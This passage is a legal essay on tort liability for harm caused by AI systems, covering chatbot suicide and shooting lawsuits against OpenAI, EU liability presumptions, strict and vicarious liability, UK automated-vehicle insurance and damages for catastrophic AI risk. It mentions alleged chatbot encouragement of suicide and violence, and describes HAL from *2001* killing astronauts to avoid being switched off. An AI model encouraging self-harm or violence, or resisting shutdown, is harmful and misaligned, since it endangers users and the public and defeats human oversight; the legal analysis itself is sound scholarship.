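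Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause because they thought a deliberate act broke the causal chain. They made exceptions, such as when a hospital or jail had custody of the person. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that someone who negligently causes a mental condition is liable for a resulting suicide only if the victim could not control the impulse. OpenAI could rely on *Tate*, but the family could reply that a superseding cause has to be unforeseeable. If OpenAI was careless because it failed to protect users who talked about suicide, then suicide was the risk it should have guarded against. The family's reply fits the purpose of the doctrine better, though a court that follows *Tate* closely would still want psychiatric evidence about Adam's state of mind.

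Sometimes the user harms somebody else. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned. Karnow made much the same argument using the McDonald's massacre. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot company may hold months of a user's conversations, while a restaurant knows almost nothing about the people who walk in.

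As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided after a trial whether a chatbot caused a user's death, and the claims in the cases described here are all allegations. In February a San Francisco court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI for joint handling, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen more complaints from one week in October, eight of them by state attorneys general.

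The closest verdict comes from a social media case, in which a California jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube were negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users (SCOCAblog, *The platform is the product*). The judge had earlier ruled that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims continue. A family may therefore need to show that a chatbot is a product to use strict liability, but they can sue in negligence either way.

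### Judging what the machine did

Even when causation is clear, a plaintiff in negligence has to prove a breach, and the evidence may be inside a model that nobody can interpret. In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2019), the legal scholar Bryan Casey proposes using *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an old rule that lets a court infer negligence from an accident of a kind that does not normally happen without it. In the classic case, *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a man in the street. He did not know what had gone wrong inside, but barrels do not usually fall out of windows if people handle them carefully, so the warehouse owner had to explain the accident.

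Suppose a driverless taxi mounts the pavement in clear weather and hits a pedestrian. On Casey's approach, she can rely on the accident itself as evidence of negligence, and the company, which has the sensor logs, has to offer a better explanation to avoid that inference. David Vladeck has proposed a similar inference that the car was defective. Res ipsa loquitur traditionally requires the defendant to have controlled whatever caused the harm. This is easy to show for a firm that builds and runs its own taxis, but harder when one company developed an AI agent and another connected it to its own systems.

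To infer negligence from an accident, jurors have to know whether such accidents normally happen without it. They know this about barrels falling onto pavements, but they don't know how often a carefully built agent deletes the wrong file. If Karnow is right that some bad decisions are inherent in such systems, accidents of that sort do happen without negligence. Failure rates from comparable agents could eventually help jurors judge what is normal, but this data would not be available to the first victims.

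Ryan Abbott, a law professor, would judge the machine's conduct directly. Under the test in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), a court decides whether a reasonable person driving would have done what the taxi did. If not, the supplier pays, and nobody has to study the code or find the engineer who made a mistake. Abbott would use this test where a computer takes over a person's job and the supplier can show that the computer is generally safer than a person. Other suppliers would remain under strict products liability, so the test is partly a reward for automating dangerous work. Once computers are routinely safer than people, he would compare them with other computers and hold people to the same standard, so a human driver could be negligent for failing to brake as fast as a machine.

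Abbott's test works well for driving because there are plenty of drivers to compare. It is much harder to apply to an AI agent that watches ten thousand bank accounts at once, because it is unclear how a reasonable person would do that. Comparing the agent with other agents doesn't solve the problem, since a court that used the safest one on the market as the standard would treat almost every other supplier as careless.

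In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale Law School professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin note that many legal rules depend on what somebody intended. An AI system has no intentions, so a company might escape those rules by giving the work to software. Ayres and Balkin would have the law either attribute intentions to the system or apply an objective standard of conduct regardless of intention, and hold the people and companies behind the system responsible. They argue that a firm that uses an AI agent in place of an employee should owe the public no less care.

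That principle is hard to dispute, and it could matter a lot in areas such as fraud and defamation, but it helps accident victims less. Negligence law already uses an objective standard, so the pedestrian would still have to prove which precautions a reasonable taxi company would have taken. Abbott's approach would at least let her avoid that by comparing the taxi with a human driver.

### The European presumptions

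In September 2022 the European Commission tried to help claimants by proposing an AI Liability Directive that would change what they have to prove. The proposal left national fault rules in place but added a rebuttable presumption, meaning a fact the court takes as proved unless the defendant disproves it. Suppose Anna has diabetes and uses a pump whose software learns from her readings and sets her insulin dose. One night it gives her too much, and she suffers brain damage. To sue the manufacturer for fault, she has to show that its carelessness led to the dose and that the dose caused her injury. Whether the dose caused her injury is a medical question, but connecting the dose to the manufacturer's carelessness could require her to explain how a machine-learning model works.

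Article 4 of the proposal would have let the court presume the first connection. Anna would have had to prove that the manufacturer broke a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, such as a legal requirement on training data quality. She would also have had to prove that the dose injured her, and it would have had to be reasonably likely that the poor data had influenced the dose. The manufacturer could then have tried to rebut the presumption. The presumption would not have helped her prove the breach, though another article would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

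In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee an agreement, and it did so later that year. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which had already passed, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so courts have yet to apply it.

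If Anna's pump is covered, she has to prove that it was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. Once she has presented a plausible claim, she can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. Under Article 10, the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the pump did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent such an injury, or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Delivering ten times the normal dose would probably be an obvious malfunction. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if that kind of injury typically follows from such a defect.

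Suppose instead that the dose was high but not absurd, and the manufacturer hands over thousands of pages of inconclusive logs. Article 10 has a further presumption for this situation. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for Anna to prove the defect or the causal link, she only has to show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can still rebut the presumption, perhaps by using the logs to show that Anna told the pump she was about to eat a large meal and then skipped it.

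The preamble also rules out Karnow's main defence, since a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. But some of the defence survives elsewhere in the directive. Unless the member state has excluded this option, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Turner's managers could have made the same argument about their asbestos-cement cover.

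Anna's position is worse if the pump worked properly and her clinic carelessly entered the wrong settings. The directive does not cover the clinic's mistake, so she would have to sue under national fault law, without the presumption that the withdrawn proposal might have given her.

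## Liability rules that do not depend on fault

In *Machines Without Principals*, Vladeck (2014) argued that most accidents involving autonomous machines would need no new law, because ordinary products liability is enough when an accident can be traced to a mistake by the people who designed, built or programmed the machine. He wanted a new form of strict liability only for accidents that nobody can trace to a human mistake.

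Vladeck explains the difference with a real accident in New Orleans. Mrs Arnold hurried into Canal Street without looking, and a car driven by Mr Reuther hit her. In 1957 a Louisiana appeal court held that Reuther was not liable, because a human being "is not a mechanical robot" and needs a moment to react. Vladeck replaces Reuther with a driverless car. If the industry's normal standard would have required the car to stop in time, Mrs Arnold would probably win. If hardly any driverless car could have stopped, she would have to prove that a better design was feasible and worth its cost, which would take an engineer and probably an economist. She might lose, but the court would be deciding a familiar question about a product.

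In Vladeck's third version, the designers have programmed the car to always avoid hitting a person, even if it must steer into a brick wall, because the car is strong enough to protect its passengers. The car instead brakes gently, misses the wall and hits Mrs Arnold, although every part worked. She would struggle to name a better design, and jurors might even find what the car did sensible.

Vladeck regards this as a milder form of a problem he takes from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL, the computer that runs a spaceship, learns that the astronauts may switch it off and kills four of them. Employers are generally not liable when an employee goes on a "frolic" of his own, and Vladeck suggests that HAL had likewise stopped being anybody's agent. The surviving astronaut could not sue HAL either, because the law does not recognise a computer as a person.

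### Making the builders share the cost

For these cases, Vladeck would have courts treat the accident itself as proof of a defect, even against strong evidence that there was none. Courts already infer defects from some unexplained accidents. Toyota received tens of thousands of complaints about cars that accelerated by themselves, but engineers could not identify the cause. An Oklahoma jury still awarded $3 million in 2013, and Toyota then moved to settle hundreds of other injury claims. But those failures followed a pattern, whereas Mrs Arnold's car made one odd decision. Vladeck acknowledges that inferring a defect from that decision is in effect strict liability, and he concedes that cases like hers may turn out not to exist.

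Normally the victim sues the manufacturer, which can recover from a supplier by showing that the supplier's part was at fault. It can't do this if nobody knows what went wrong, so Vladeck would adapt "common enterprise" liability, which the Federal Trade Commission uses against groups of related companies that defraud consumers. The manufacturer, the sensor maker and the software firm would all be liable, and the victim would not have to work out which of them had failed.

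This would solve part of Karnow's problem with Alef, since a court would no longer have to single out one component. But the companies Vladeck describes set out to build a car together. The pilots, control towers and weather stations behind Alef might just about count as a common enterprise, but the owners of AI agents that happen to meet on the internet would not.

Vladeck argues for strict liability on the grounds that people should not bear losses that were not their fault, and that the makers of driverless cars can spread the cost through the price of the cars. Strict liability would also save the expense of litigating accidents that nobody can explain, and he thinks predictable costs would be better for innovation than an uncertain search for fault. He does not rely on danger, as courts do with explosives, because he expects driverless cars to be safer than human drivers. Mrs Arnold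 is an awkward example for the argument about blameless victims, since she ran into the road without looking.

Abbott, among others, objects that strict liability can penalise the makers of a machine that replaces more dangerous people. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 people a year and have to pay for the 40 injuries they cause carelessly. Driverless cars then replace them and injure only 50. If the makers have to pay for all 50, they pay for more injuries than the drivers did, although their cars are twice as safe. The extra cost raises the price of driverless cars, which may lead some people to keep driving themselves. Vladeck's rule mostly avoids this problem because it covers only unexplained accidents. A broader rule would not avoid it unless human drivers became strictly liable too.

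Another objection is that users may take less care if somebody else always pays. Vladeck avoids this problem by assuming that the person in the car had nothing to do with the accident. This assumption is harder to make about AI agents, because their users choose the task and often the permissions. Someone who gives an agent access to a company's bank account and never checks what it does has contributed to any loss that results. A rule that held only the developer liable would ignore this, and would also weaken the duties of the professional users whom Selbst discusses.

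### Treating the machine as an employee

Vicarious liability could make whoever uses an AI system pay for the harm it causes. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws an analogy to agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others (their "principals"). According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, a computer program is at present only a tool of the person who uses it.

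The analogy works well for instructions. Kolt imagines a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user does not say what the agent may sell or which sales tactics are unacceptable. Human agents often get instructions this vague, and the law requires them to interpret the instructions reasonably and sometimes to ask for clarification. They must also tell the principal important facts, act loyally and usually get consent before delegating work. These requirements would be sensible for software too.

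Enforcing them is harder. A firm can withhold an employee's bonus or sue him, but financial penalties do not change how software behaves unless somebody designs it to respond to them, and an agent with its own finances to protect would have a conflict of interest. An AI agent may also work too fast for a person to supervise. Kolt points out that many failures come from incompetence rather than disloyalty, so better incentives would not prevent them.

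Kolt finds agency law more helpful on when a principal should be liable. Principals are liable for wrongs they authorised, and also for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. A similar rule for AI could reach developers and deployers as well as users. But liability for carelessness is still negligence and covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits machines this unpredictable.

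He also warns against applying agency law too literally. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has, so a firm could protect itself by controlling its AI agent less, for example by leaving out an off switch. Kolt would instead allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to pay for it. That avoids the bad incentive, but these may be different parties. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) adds that such proposals rely heavily on the common law and leave out other legal systems.

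Huberman has a better answer to the frolic problem. He relies on *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), in which a drunk Coast Guard sailor turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock for no apparent reason, causing the ship inside to fall against the drydock and damage it. The government had not authorised this, and the particular act was not foreseeable in the way negligence requires. The court still held the government liable, because damage by sailors crossing the drydock drunk was a characteristic risk of running a ship. It would not have held the government liable if the sailor had damaged something in the street on his way back.

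Huberman argues that unwanted behaviour is likewise a characteristic risk of deploying an autonomous machine, so the deployer should be liable for the machine's wrongs even if nobody could have predicted the particular act. Under this rule, a deployer could not use Karnow's superseding-cause defence if the act was connected to the job the machine was doing.

The deployer would be liable only if the machine did something that would be a tort if a person had done it. If a driverless car missed a stop sign and hit a pedestrian, for instance, the court would decide whether a reasonable driver would have seen the sign. This is close to Abbott's test, but Huberman would hold the deployer liable, who may be a user or a distributor. He calls the machine a "pure legal agent", meaning that it can make its deployer liable but has no legal personality. The victim can't sue it, and the deployer can't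 recover the money from it the way an employer sometimes can from an employee.

Mrs Arnold would therefore lose under Huberman's rule if the court thought a reasonable driver might also have braked gently, though she could win under Vladeck's. Huberman accepts such results because he thinks paying for every injury, however well the machine behaved, would be foreign to tort law. Like Abbott's rule, his is also weak when the machine does a job that no person could do.

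### The insurer pays first

In the United Kingdom, victims of self-driving car accidents can be paid before anyone decides whether the maker or the user is liable. Ordinary motor insurance covers damage caused by the driver's fault, as Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead* explains, but in a self-driving car the fault is more likely to lie with the vehicle. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* requires the insurer to compensate people inside and outside the car for death, injury and most property damage.

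The insurer can then claim from anyone else who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer of a faulty sensor. Companies can still argue about fault among themselves, but only after the amount owed to the victim has been settled. If nobody else is liable, the insurer bears the loss and its customers eventually pay through their premiums. This resembles Karnow's Turing Registry, except that private motor insurers pay the claims.

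Users keep some responsibility. The person in charge cannot recover from the insurer if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when that was inappropriate. A policy can also exclude cover for an insured person's own injuries if they resulted directly from a failure to install an update that the person should have known was critical to safety. Mrs Arnold could claim, but a court would probably reduce her damages because she ran into the road.

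The victim still has to prove causation. It is enough that the vehicle partly caused the accident, but the Act does not define "caused" further. Suppose a van runs into the back of a self-driving car waiting at a red light. The collision would not have happened had the car not been there, but a court would hardly say that the car caused it. Courts will therefore still have to decide which factual causes count as causes under the Act. A harder case would be a cyclist who swerves and falls when a self-driving car brakes suddenly in front of her. She would have to show that the braking contributed to her fall, but she would not have to show why the car braked or whether anyone could have predicted it.

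In January 2022 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission published a joint report on automated vehicles. They recommended a new authorisation system under which the person in the driving seat would no longer be criminally responsible for how the car drove itself. They also recommended keeping the insurer's liability and applying it to any vehicle authorised as self-driving. Browne Jacobson's *Automated vehicle insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* also describes this change. The commissions wanted companies to keep driving data for 39 months so that it would still be available when insurers needed it to settle claims.

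Parliament adopted most of this in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, but the new system is not fully in operation, and the government said in 2025 that it planned to complete the system in the second half of 2027. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) shows that the safety principles for authorising vehicles were still in draft in September 2026. A month later, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discussed the criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services in London.

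Section 2 of the earlier Act, which covers automated vehicles, has been in force since April 2021. It originally applied only to vehicles on an official list, and the government does not appear to have listed any. British courts have therefore had little chance to decide what "caused" means.

### Electronic persons and high-risk systems

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to look into a more radical long-term solution, which was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. Its resolution also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

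In April 2018 more than 150 experts in law, robotics, ethics and other fields published an open letter against giving robots legal personality. They argued that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and misunderstood their unpredictability, partly under the influence of science fiction. They also thought that legal personality was inappropriate on legal and ethical grounds.

The Commission never proposed electronic personality, and in 2019 an expert group it had appointed found no need for it. The critics were right on the practical question, because a robot can pay damages only if somebody gives it money or insures it, and the law can require insurance without making the robot a person. Vladeck suggested something similar for driverless cars, in which the car would hold the policy and a switch would disable it if the insurance lapsed, but the insurance would still pay the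 victim.

By October 2020 the Parliament had also decided that AI systems did not need legal personality. It now asked the Commission for strict liability for the *operators* of high-risk AI, those who controlled the risk and benefited from the system, including some firms that provided back-end support. Operators would not escape liability by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. They would have to carry insurance, and compensation for death or injury would be capped at €2 million. Operators of other AI systems would be liable unless they proved they were not at fault.

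This would have removed Karnow's main defence for high-risk systems, though victims would still have had to prove causation. The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive instead of adopting the plan, and later withdrew the directive. National fault law therefore still mostly governs operators such as Anna's clinic.

### Damages for a catastrophe that has not happened

Vladeck and Huberman reject danger as a reason for strict liability because they have in mind machines that should be safer than people. Gabriel Weil, who is concerned with AI systems that could kill millions, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and deploying some advanced systems as abnormally dangerous, like blasting.

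Under American law, an activity generally qualifies for strict liability if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Weil thinks advanced AI can meet this test because nobody knows how to make it reliably safe. He also fears that a negligence case would focus on whether the developer omitted some standard precaution, when the real mistake may have been to build or release the system at all. More than a billion people now use AI, which makes it harder to show that the activity is not in common use, but very few companies train the most powerful models. Even this form of strict liability requires the risk to be foreseeable.

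Strict liability would still give developers too little reason to prevent the worst disasters. A company can lose no more than it owns, however many people it kills, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no courts or plaintiffs left. Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a similar but smaller accident occurs, so that developers pay for this risk earlier.

Suppose a new AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten million people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the total loss is $100 trillion, and the expected loss is $100 million. The system also has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a smaller accident with $5 million in ordinary damages, which have an expected cost of $50,000. To make the developer bear the expected cost of the catastrophe as well, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages if the smaller accident occurred, because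 a one-in-a-hundred chance of paying $10 billion has an expected cost of $100 million.

Suppose that a safety measure costing $20 million would halve both risks. Under ordinary damages, it would save the developer an expected $25,000, so a company interested only in profit would not adopt it. Under Weil's rule, it would save an expected sum of just over $50 million.

The calculation works only if the same precaution reduces both risks. If the developer finds a cheap way to prevent only the small accident, it removes its expected liability without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil would therefore reserve the largest awards for accidents where preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of the greater one. The developer must also be able to pay $10 billion, so Weil wants compulsory insurance.

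American courts would find such an award hard to accept. They usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, a requirement that Weil would drop. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would rarely be constitutional, and this one would be 2,000 times. Supporters could cite a 1993 case in which the Court upheld an award 526 times the ordinary damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much greater losses. But that scheme had an identifiable target, whereas Weil's award would depend on a jury's estimate of the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the jury put that chance at one in ten thousand instead of one in a million, the award would rise from $10 billion to $1 trillion.

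Cristian Trout accepts that ordinary liability cannot deal with such disasters but proposes a different remedy in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). The government would make developers pay for cover against catastrophe before any accident, at a price based on a survey of experts, including the developers. He argues that this would use developers' private knowledge better than the alternatives and make it clearer to them which risks to reduce. In the example above, the fee would be about $100 million. Trout's scheme still depends on guesses about the probability of catastrophe, but no single jury would have to make them after one accident.
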